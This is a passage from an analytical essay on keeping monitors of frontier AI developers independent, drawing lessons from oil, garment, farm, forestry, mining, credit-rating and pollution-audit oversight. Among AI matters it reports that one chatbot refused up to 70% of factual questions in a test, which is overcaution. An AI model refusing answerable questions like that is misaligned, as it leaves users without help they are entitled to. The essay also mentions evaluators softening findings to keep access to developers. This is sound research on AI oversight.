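Alyeska has also used the contract to limit what the council studies. In 2000 arbitrators agreed with the company that the council could not spend its money commenting on the pipeline's spill plan, because the contract covered only the terminal and tankers. Five years later Alyeska objected to a $25,000 study of oil industry profits. Nelson reported in *Prince William Sound RCAC sues Alyeska* that the council went to court, choosing a public lawsuit over private arbitration so that people could follow the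 argument. The council pointed out that Alyeska often gave cost as a reason for not doing things, which was a fair reason to study profits. But Alyeska's objection also had some merit, since a council free to investigate anything about the oil business could find many things to bargain over.

Secrecy caused a different problem. To join the 1996 study of tanker risks, the council had to promise that its four representatives would keep some of the companies' confidential information from the public and the rest of the council. Critics objected, and Devens answered that the alternative was to take no part. An embedded monitor at a frontier developer faces much the same choice between accepting confidentiality and being left out.

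The board has also struggled to keep its seats filled with active members. In the first years some board members gave 20 to 40 hours a week, but by 2000 Devens was complaining of absenteeism, and the board had never used its power to remove an inactive member organisation. The recreation group on the board closed in 2014. According to PWSRCAC's *Creation and Appointment of Temporary Recreation Seat* (2023), a travel industry association and an economic development district then applied for seats, and the board approved neither. It may have had good reasons, but a board that picks its own members can also keep out groups it finds awkward. Yearly federal certification partly guards against this.

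Relations with the industry were poor at first. GAO's *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993) found considerable mistrust and repeated quarrels over the scope of studies and the release of results, although it found the finances in order. In 1995 the council and Alyeska agreed to keep each other informed and avoid surprises. Devens thought the council became more effective once it raised disagreements face to face instead of through the press. A monitor that was slowly being captured might report the same improvement, so the harsh 2023 report is important evidence of independence.

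### Garment factories in Bangladesh

Clothing brands have long relied on social audits, in which a private firm checks how a factory treats its workers and reports to the factory or its customers. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Weeks earlier, an auditing firm had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited at least two of its factories under a code that many European brands shared. The organisation behind the code said that its audits did not cover the strength of buildings.

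Within weeks of the collapse, unions and brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories included 40 companies, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 companies had joined. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. A chief safety inspector, whom neither side could direct, ran the inspections. Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and unions could take brands to binding arbitration for breaking their promises.

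The inspectors examined wiring, fire exits and columns, but not wages or most other labour issues. Inspections began in earnest in February 2014, and about a dozen factories had to evacuate temporarily. *Bangladesh blowback*, an article in ISHN, a magazine for safety professionals, reported that the Accord posted photographs of cracked columns and locked exits on its website, with repair deadlines. Workers, customers and journalists could therefore see which factories were dangerous, whereas a brand might have kept the results of a social audit to itself.

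In two years the inspectors covered 1,500 factories and found 54,432 faults, about 36 per factory, according to the Ethical Trading Initiative, whose members include companies that signed the Accord. By then factories had fixed only about a fifth of the faults. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reported that by November 2017 progress on repairs had reached 80% across more than 1,600 factories, and nearly 95% of factories had removed lockable gates. The Accord had also resolved 208 complaints about health and safety.

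When the figure stood at 80%, only 120 factories, about one in 13, had finished every repair from their first inspection. A factory that had rewired its sewing floor but not strengthened its columns could score well and still be deadly. Inspectors had not confirmed all of the repairs either, since a similar total in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* combines faults that were "reported or verified as fixed". The reports have used a revised method since January 2026 and shown progress on the most dangerous faults separately, according to International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*.

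The unions used arbitration twice. In 2016 the two global federations brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers repair factories on time. The threat of a binding ruling clearly pushed both brands to settle. In the published settlement, one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for the kind of repairs the unions had complained about, at more than 150 factories. But the brands' names stayed secret, so their customers could not judge them, and the settlements were less open than the factory inspections.

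Factory owners were the most persistent critics. They had no seats on the steering committee, yet had to make expensive repairs for customers who kept pressing them to lower their prices. The government disliked having a foreign-led body do the work of its own inspectors. Labour groups complained that subcontractors outside the Accord remained unsafe.

In June 2020 a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Brands, unions and manufacturers each hold six of the 18 seats on its board, which answered the owners' complaint but gave the inspected companies a third of the votes. The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left* reported that more than a year and a half later, 1,039 factories had not finished their repairs, almost as many as before the handover. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* reported that over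 a decade after the collapse, 665 of 1,800 factories had corrected their original faults.

The manufacturers' seats may have slowed the work, but they can't be the whole explanation. The pandemic interrupted inspections, the council was short of staff, and inspectors kept adding new faults and boilers to the list. The difficult repairs had also fallen behind under the Accord. Anybody can look up a factory by name and see its progress, a good practice that survived the handover.

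### Tomato farms in Florida

The Fair Food Program gives workers a larger part in finding faults. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, spent years campaigning against restaurant chains that bought Florida tomatoes. Taco Bell's parent company signed an agreement in 2005, and McDonald's, Burger King and others followed. The buyers pay a small premium per pound, which goes to the pickers, and promise to buy only from growers who follow a code of conduct. The programme spread to most of Florida's tomato industry in 2011.

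Workers learn their rights from other workers, during paid time, and can call a complaint line at any hour. A separate organisation, the Fair Food Standards Council, takes the calls and inspects the farms. Its inspectors aim to interview at least half of the workers present, which makes it hard for a grower to sway the findings by coaching a few of them. If the council suspends a grower, the participating buyers must stop buying from that grower. For some offences, such as forced labour, a grower can be suspended without the usual chance to fix the problem first.

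Suppose a crew leader has been cheating pickers out of an hour's pay each day. A worker calls the complaint line, an investigator compares the time records with interviews with the rest of the crew, and the grower repays everyone affected and corrects the system. The caller doesn't need to sue, and the coalition has no say over the finding. If the grower refuses, it risks losing customers worth far more than the wages.

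The programme has resolved thousands of complaints. Federal prosecutors brought several forced-labour cases on Florida farms before it began, and have since had little reason to return to the farms it covers. But most of the evidence comes from the programme and its admirers, and nobody has run a controlled study. The programme also works only where participating companies buy a large enough share of the crop. Wendy's has refused to join, and a grower that sells mainly to companies outside the programme has less to lose by breaking its rules.

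Capture by the affected group is less of a danger here than in most monitoring, because the programme's stated purpose is to protect the workers who complain. The programme is therefore a good model for monitoring, say, the treatment of people who label data for AI developers, but a poorer one for a monitor that has promised to protect people outside its own group.

### Miners and factory safety committees

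American coal mines give the best statistical evidence that organised workers can make a dangerous industry safer. Federal law lets a miners' representative accompany government inspectors and request an inspection. Miners without a union have these rights too, but a union can supply a trained representative and defend anyone the company punishes for speaking up.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010. After adjusting for differences between the mines, she found that unionisation was associated with 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as amputations and fractures, and 29 to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare. Union mines also reported more injuries in total, which on its own would suggest that unions made mines more dangerous. Morantz thought the higher total reflected fuller reporting,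 since a sore back is easier to leave out of the record than a crushed hand.

Nobody assigned unions to mines at random, so unmeasured differences could explain part of the gap. Unions may have lasted longer in mines with better managers, for example. The study also can't separate the effect of a union accompanying inspectors from the effects of everything else it does.

An experiment in Bangladesh avoids the problem of selection, although it tested something smaller. The law there already required garment factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored it or had committees that did little. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with a group of foreign clothing companies and 84 of their suppliers. The companies enforced the requirement at randomly chosen factories but not yet at the others. Enforcement improved compliance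 and made the committees more active. It had small positive effects on measures of safety, and there was no sign that it reduced wages or employment. The better-managed factories improved most.

The experiment was too small and short to show whether committees prevent deaths. Its factories also supplied companies that were already attentive to safety, so the effects might differ elsewhere. Still, it helps explain why workers sometimes give way on joint committees, since their membership did little until someone the factory could not ignore insisted that the committee do its job.

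### The Forest Stewardship Council

Companies, environmentalists and social groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993 to certify wood from well-managed forests. Its members belong to economic, social or environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the votes and members from poorer countries hold the other half. A timber company can't outvote its critics by recruiting more timber companies, because the new members would share the economic chamber's existing third.

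This balance has prevented an open takeover, but people disagree about whether it has protected the standards. In 2014 the members voted to protect most of the large untouched forests in certified areas, which would have been unlikely if the industry had controlled the council. Years of argument followed over how to apply the decision. Greenpeace International, one of the founding members, left in 2018, complaining that the council applied its rules unevenly and had become a tool for logging in some high-risk regions. Supporters replied that uncertified logging was usually worse and that leaving would not improve it.

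Studies have found different effects of certification on deforestation. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) found that certification reduced deforestation by about five percentage points between 2000 and 2008. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no significant effect in Mexico. Both studies compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones, so the effect may depend on the country.

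Equal votes in the governing body also do little to improve forest inspections. Private firms carry out the inspections, and the forestry companies choose and pay those firms, which creates problems of its own. A chamber of environmentalists can write a strict rule about old trees, but its members aren't present when an inspector decides whether to report that one was cut down.

### How these cases differ from the failures

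The Alaskan council, the Accord and the Florida programme all have narrow mandates. It is hard to pass off a demand for higher wages as a complaint about a tank liner or a fire door. Union shareholders, by contrast, could present almost any vote as good corporate governance. The Forest Stewardship Council has a much broader purpose, responsible forestry, which gives its members more concessions to trade with one another and more room to disagree about whether they have succeeded.

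It also helps when the overseers have opposed interests, but the kind of opposition matters. In New England most of the appointed members wanted to catch fish, so they could agree at the public's expense. In Alaska the members wanted different things but shared a fear of oil spills. The Accord's unions and brands had a more direct conflict, and each had reason to object if the other tried to change an inspection result. The public still needs a representative who shares its interests, because two opponents can also make a deal at the expense of everyone who is absent.

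Separating the inspectors from the affected group seems at least as important. The Accord's chief inspector reported cracks whether or not doing so suited the unions, and the Florida coalition doesn't investigate or decide complaints. The union funds Agrawal studied also had an outside adviser, but it applied guidelines the federation had written, and its votes still followed union membership. So a separate inspector gives little protection if the group controls the standard and can change it quietly.

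Publishing findings limits what anyone can bargain with. Once a photograph of a cracked column is on a website, a union can't offer to keep it secret in return for a pay rise. The union could still offer to stop pressing for repairs, so publishing which repairs are unfinished at each factory matters as much as publishing the first report. California's environmental lawsuits lack this protection, because a challenger can settle without anybody learning whether the builder dealt with the complaint.

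A ban on private settlements would go further, but none of these arrangements fully imposes one. The Alaskan council comes closest, because it has little to settle. The Accord's arbitration had more force but ended in settlements with unnamed brands. A sensible rule would let a monitor with real power settle only on terms that fix the fault it reported, and would require it to publish those terms.

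These features occurred together, so the cases can't show how much each contributed. The groups also had outside help. Alaska had a federal law and a state regulator, the Accord had brands whose business the factories needed, and the Florida programme had large buyers under pressure from their customers. An affected group with the same rules but no such backing might be honest and still change very little.

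## Which affected groups have a stake in monitoring AI developers

No affected group yet seems to have a place inside a frontier developer like the one Alaskan communities have at the Valdez oil terminal. OpenAI's four assessors are all research labs, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Publishers, workers, parents and neighbours monitor developers from outside, through lawsuits, product tests and campaigns.

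In a more formal arrangement, a group could take one of four roles. A complainant reports faults for somebody else to verify. An adviser supplies knowledge but has no vote. A board member votes on a monitor's budget, rules and director. An inspector decides the findings. Having a stake does little harm when the group is a complainant, because somebody else checks its complaints, but it can do a great deal of harm when the group is an inspector.

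### Publishers, artists and the press

Rights holders can detect copying of their own work more easily than most monitors could. A novelist can recognise a page of her book in a chatbot's answer, and a newspaper can see from its server logs how often a developer's software has copied its website. Rights holders also want licence fees and damages, so they have a reason to pursue findings about copying and to drop them once the developer pays.

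Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and their case revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping the pirated library was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Testing Claude's behaviour would not have uncovered the downloads. But the settlement ended the case before a trial that might have brought out more of the company's records, and the authors had no duty to continue for the public's benefit. Still, a judge had to approve the terms and anyone could read them, unlike the private deals that end many of California's environmental lawsuits.

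News organisations are in an odder position because they already report on AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. News organisations usually defend such deals by saying that their reporters work separately from the people who sign the contracts. Some journalists have used that freedom, including an editor at The Atlantic who attacked its deal with OpenAI in an article the magazine published.

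Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which denies the lawsuit's allegations. Readers could still check some of the magazine's complaints about OpenAI's assessors independently. Apollo, one of the assessors, stated in its own announcement that OpenAI could withhold information on grounds such as security and choose which employees Apollo spoke to.

An outlet that is suing a developer is tempted to publish too much against it, but the disclosure appears under the article. A licence is harder for readers to allow for, because it tempts the outlet to leave stories out, which leaves no article to carry a disclosure.

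### Unions

Union members know which tasks an employer has handed to an AI agent, how often somebody has to correct its work, and who lost a job. Their unions want to protect jobs and pay, and may want money to retrain members. A union would be tempted to emphasise evidence of job losses, and to say little about faults in a product if its developer had paid for the retraining.

Teachers are the clearest case so far. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, which has about 1.8 million members, announced a national academy to train teachers in using AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it $23 million, nearly all of it from Microsoft and OpenAI. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, so the funding comes to less than $60 per teacher.

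Critics said the companies were paying for access to classrooms. The union answered that AI was coming into schools anyway, and that it was better for teachers to design the training than for the companies to do it. That is reasonable, since $60 is not much to pay for a teacher who can spot a bad product. But $60 is also cheap marketing if the teacher then recommends the funder's chatbot to a class of 30.

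The union has kept criticising the industry. It opposed federal attempts to stop states regulating AI, and in January 2026 it left the social network X over sexualised images of children that xAI's chatbot had produced. However, xAI does not fund the academy, so the union's departure from X is weak evidence of how it would respond to a comparable fault in ChatGPT. A better test would be to compare what the union publishes about the three funders' classroom products with what it publishes about their competitors'.

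### Parents and child-safety groups

Parents can notice a change in a child who has talked to a chatbot every night for two months. They mostly want their children to be safe, and the public wants that too. But the organisations that speak for parents also need donations and political victories, and a developer can help with both.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, apps and AI products for families, has both fought OpenAI and worked with it. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a Common Sense-sponsored bill on children's use of chatbots. The next month its founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative to restore the vetoed protections, and OpenAI responded with its own initiative. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under the terms of both initiatives,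 the one with more "yes" votes would win.

OpenAI and Common Sense merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026), the joint measure would require companies to estimate or check users' ages, and would ban targeted advertising to children and the sharing of their data without parental consent. Common Sense dropped its proposals to ban phones in schools and to let families sue AI companies when chatbots caused harm, according to a news report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign committee and was still its only funder in April, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

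LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two other campaign groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. Common Sense Media (2026) in effect answered this criticism when it announced the deal, calling the measure the strongest of its kind in the country and pointing out that it had written the text itself. Steyer said that working together was better than confusing voters with rival initiatives.

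The compromise could have been sensible even for someone who cared only about children. Suppose Common Sense gave its own initiative a 40% chance against a rich opponent, and the joint one an 80% chance. The compromise would then make sense if the joint measure were more than half as good. But the right to sue mattered more for monitoring than for most other purposes. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, as the one writers brought against Anthropic did, and a family can sue without waiting for a regulator.

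As a campaigner, Common Sense was free to bargain, and it did so in public. The problem is that it also rates OpenAI's products. Its record before the merger is good. In November 2025, almost two years into an earlier partnership with OpenAI, it judged ChatGPT and three competing chatbots unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. Parents now have more reason to question its next rating, whether or not anything has changed. If a future law requires child-safety audits, a group that has campaigned with a developer's money should not audit that developer.

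### Communities near data centres

People who live beside a data centre know about the noise, the air and the water supply, and they can count what the company brings onto the site. They have no special knowledge of the models inside it.

In Memphis, xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines before it had air-pollution permits for them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity that worked with local residents, photographed the site from the air in March 2025 and counted 35 turbines, though xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The city's mayor said that the others were not running, but the charity's thermal images in April showed 33 giving off heat. Such images can also help people roughly estimate a site's computing capacity, which companies often keep secret, from its power supply.

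Supporters of the project could point to tests that the city commissioned in June, which found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, although critics objected that ozone was not among them. In July the county health department gave xAI permits for 15 turbines. Supporters also stressed jobs and tax revenue, and the city decided to spend a quarter of its property tax from xAI on neighbourhoods within five miles of the site.

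That money could help people who have put up with the pollution, but it also gives them a reason to want the data centre to grow. A residents' group that depended on the money might stop counting turbines. Still, it is easier to trust an interested party to monitor noise and air quality than most other subjects, because anyone with the same instrument can repeat the measurement.

### Rival developers

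Rival frontier developers understand a developer's work better than any other outsiders do, so they know which safeguards are affordable and which excuses are false. They can also gain customers by publicising its faults, but would rather not draw attention to faults in their own products.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results that August. Each company reported some results that favoured the other. Both had relaxed some safeguards to let the other test more freely. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with misuse more readily than Claude, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often behaved better than Claude. OpenAI found that in one test of factual accuracy Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and got more wrong.

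The exercise was voluntary, and either side could have retaliated for a harsh report in the next round. Repeated dealings may help a company and its regulator cooperate, but the easiest way for two competitors to cooperate might be to report leniently on each other. The competitors' test methods are safer to rely on than their verdicts, because an independent tester can rerun a test without trusting the company that first ran it.

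Anthropic has also begun talks with Hugging Face about acting as an evaluator. Hugging Face does not train frontier models, but it hosts openly available ones that compete with Anthropic's. It has also experienced an attack by AI agents, as the victim of the July break-in. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but this rule would not exclude a competitor that profits when Anthropic does badly.

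### The AI safety movement

AI safety organisations have a stake in monitoring because they gain grants, jobs and influence when people take the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously, although they are not an affected group in the ordinary sense. They also have knowledge that few others can match, since many of their researchers were studying deception and loss of control before most governments were aware of these problems.

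METR has attracted more criticism for its ties to the movement than any other monitor. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by a former OpenAI researcher, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former Anthropic employees. METR has also disclosed personal relationships that add to these ties.

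*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces similar ties across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. Page Hedley, for instance, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism. He now runs Guidelight, one of the twelve organisations. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. His two posts link two of OpenAI's four assessors to each other, rather than linking METR to a developer, and might make each assessor slower to criticise the other.

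Such ties show that people know one another and often think alike, but the financial charge is more serious. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post by the writer Kevin Bass that drew nearly five million views. Bass argued that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic, that this stake helped fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and that both supported METR. Protos did not check his claims.

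Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife had moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, and later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion. If a METR report moved Anthropic's value by 1%, the stake's value could change by up to $77 million, which is more than METR raised in the six months to August.

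The later steps are weaker. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said they had not gone to Coefficient Giving. METR doesn't list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes a pooled fund run by Longview, through which other donors' money could reach METR. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but that policy doesn't exclude shareholders who don't work there.

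Money and belief would also bias METR in different directions. A monitor that wanted to protect Anthropic's share price would play down the company's faults, while one that believed AI might end humanity would report them on weaker evidence. Critics who make both accusations need to explain which error they expect. The most coherent version of the combined accusation is that METR is alarmed about AI in general but lenient with Anthropic, which many in the movement regard as the most careful developer.

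METR's published work only modestly supports that version. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the lowest available answer to the key question was "<50%". Five of the 16 at first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* called the evidence inadequate, although Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use. A monitor protecting Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion without exposing the survey.

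METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains a more damaging admission. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had affected its judgement calls, and that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The pressure came from all four companies, so this is evidence that METR depends on access, not that it is loyal to one of them. But METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, and outsiders would need such comparisons to find out whether it favours Anthropic.

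It can be hard to tell whom a report helps. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. People worried about losing control of AI would find the estimate alarming, but an investor might find it attractive. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

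METR's policy is to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict of interest would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same conflict with an oil company in place of an AI company, and many people would probably trust that assessment less. This is a good reason to pair METR with a monitor from outside the movement, though it does not make METR's findings wrong.

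Journalists who cover AI developers also have a stake in monitoring them. Transformer, an AI news outlet, discloses in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

### If nobody with a stake could take part

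A rule against all these ties would be simple but would leave few people able to do the work. Barnes argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers. If a rule excluded them as well as publishers, unions and parents, the work would probably fall to general consultants who learn what they know from the developers and may have other business with them, as Accenture has with Anthropic.

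A rule that excluded only some groups with a stake could be worse. If the rule barred a union because its members might lose their jobs but accepted engineers who had recently left OpenAI, the monitors would look neutral while sharing much of the industry's outlook.

However, the oil comparison also suggests that who hires an expert may matter more than where the expert used to work. Billie Pirner Garde gained expertise from her past work for Alyeska, but she wrote her severe report on the Valdez terminal for the citizens' council, not for the company.

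Restricting people by role and subject makes more sense. A teachers' union official could sit on a monitor's board but leave the room when the board discussed classroom products made by the union's funders. A publisher in a lawsuit could submit evidence of copying but have no say in the finding.

Of the groups in the table below, only neighbours and safety researchers are suited to inspecting. Neighbours can publish measurements that others can repeat. Safety researchers have scarce skills, so they have to be included despite their bias, with a second inspector to balance it.

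| Group | Most suitable role | Subject | What to keep it away from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers, artists and news organisations | Complainant | Copying of protected or private text | Judging training data while suing or licensing |
| Unions | Board member | Effects on jobs and working conditions | Decisions about products whose makers fund the union's training |
| Parents and child-safety groups | Complainant, or board member if they take no developer's money | Harm to children in daily use | Auditing a developer that has paid for their campaigns |
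| Communities near data centres | Inspector | Noise, air and water around the site | Judging the models |
| Rival developers | Adviser | Test methods and the cost of safeguards | Any verdict on a competitor |
| AI safety movement | Inspector, alongside one from outside the movement | Dangerous abilities and loss of control | Choosing all the inspectors or deciding alone which risks matter |

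## Paying monitors without making them dependent

A monitor with no stake of its own can still come to depend on whoever pays it. An engineer who has never owned shares in an AI company may hesitate to criticise a developer if her job depends on that developer renewing a contract. Funding the monitor from another source can remove that pressure, but it often creates a similar one, because donors, ministries and trade unions can also stop paying.

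### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor finds a fault that its client wants left out of the report, and the auditor would lose the client by including it. Let *V* be the value of keeping the client, *L* the auditor's loss if somebody exposes a false report, and *p* the chance of exposure. An auditor that cared only about money would report honestly if *p* × *L* was greater than *V*, which means *p* must exceed *V*/*L*. If the client is worth $2 million and the auditor would lose $10 million from exposure, *p* must exceed 20%.

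Several measures can therefore make honesty profitable for the auditor. Another source of income reduces *V*, a second inspection raises *p*, and a licence the auditor could lose raises *L*.

Small auditors are harder to deter because they can't lose more than they have. If an auditor had only $3 million at risk, the chance of exposure would have to be 67% to offset the value of the same $2 million client. If it had less than $2 million at risk, even certain exposure wouldn't be enough. Second inspections also miss some false reports. If they catch only half, a 20% chance of exposure requires re-inspecting 40% of the auditor's work.

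Most auditors are more honest than this rule assumes, but a developer that can choose among several will tend to hire whichever gives it the least trouble. Lenient firms can therefore come to dominate the market even if none of them lies.

### Whom the monitor has to please

Every source of money gives somebody the power to withdraw it.

| Source of money | Whom the monitor is afraid to offend | What it may be tempted to do |
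|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer, and others that might hire it | Soften or omit faults |
| Philanthropy | Its largest donors | Adopt their view of which risks matter |
| Dues from member organisations | Any member it can't afford to lose | Press the members' complaints, then drop them when the members settle |
| A levy shared out by a neutral body | Whoever runs the body | Avoid criticising the body's methods or board |
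| Government grants | The ministers and officials who control the budget | Follow the government's current policy on AI |
| Insurers | The insurer | Ignore harms that would never lead to a claim |

Dues can stop a monitor from reporting its own side's failings, even though they look like the most democratic source of funding. If three unions paid for a monitor of workplace AI, the monitor would find it hard to report that one of them had ignored its members' complaints.

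### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies show what happens when an inspector's income moves from the people who read its reports to the companies it inspects. A bond is a loan that investors make to a company, and a rating is an agency's grade of how likely the company is to repay it. A better grade lets the company borrow more cheaply. The agencies used to charge investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

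*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to test whether charging issuers affected ratings. It compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose and the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

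The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the rise cut the issuer's borrowing costs by a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974. The study can't prove that S&P's earlier ratings were the accurate ones, since an agency that works for investors might be too cautious. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because the fee was likely to be larger or because the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. An agency only correcting its past caution would probably have raised the others too.

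Charging readers can also bias a monitor. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes evidence that investor-paid ratings can favour the positions that the paying investors hold. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably harder to mislead. An affected group that funds a monitor is in much the same position as the paying investors, so its monitor also needs expert readers outside the group.

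Owners can influence a monitor's judgements, as clients can. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had large investments more favourably than S&P did.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, still prefers charging issuers. It argues that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and notes that better-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. That shows the credit rating agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. But all the grades could still have been too high, which matters more to someone deciding whether an investment, or an AI model, is safe enough.

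### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing how auditors are paid can make them honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

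But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed the audits there in four ways over two years:

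1. The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges carried out back-checks. They made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

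The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, much of the reporting was false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new arrangement cut that rate by about 80%, so roughly one reading in 20 was still false.

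In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants where the pool paid them than at plants that paid them directly, so the new system did not just attract more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimated reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few very high readings at plants under the old system are capped.

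Honest audits led only the worst polluters to clean up, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was no more than one and a half times the limit.

### What the experiment can't separate

Each plant in the new system received every part of the package, so the experiment can't show how much any one part achieved. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the back-checks. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

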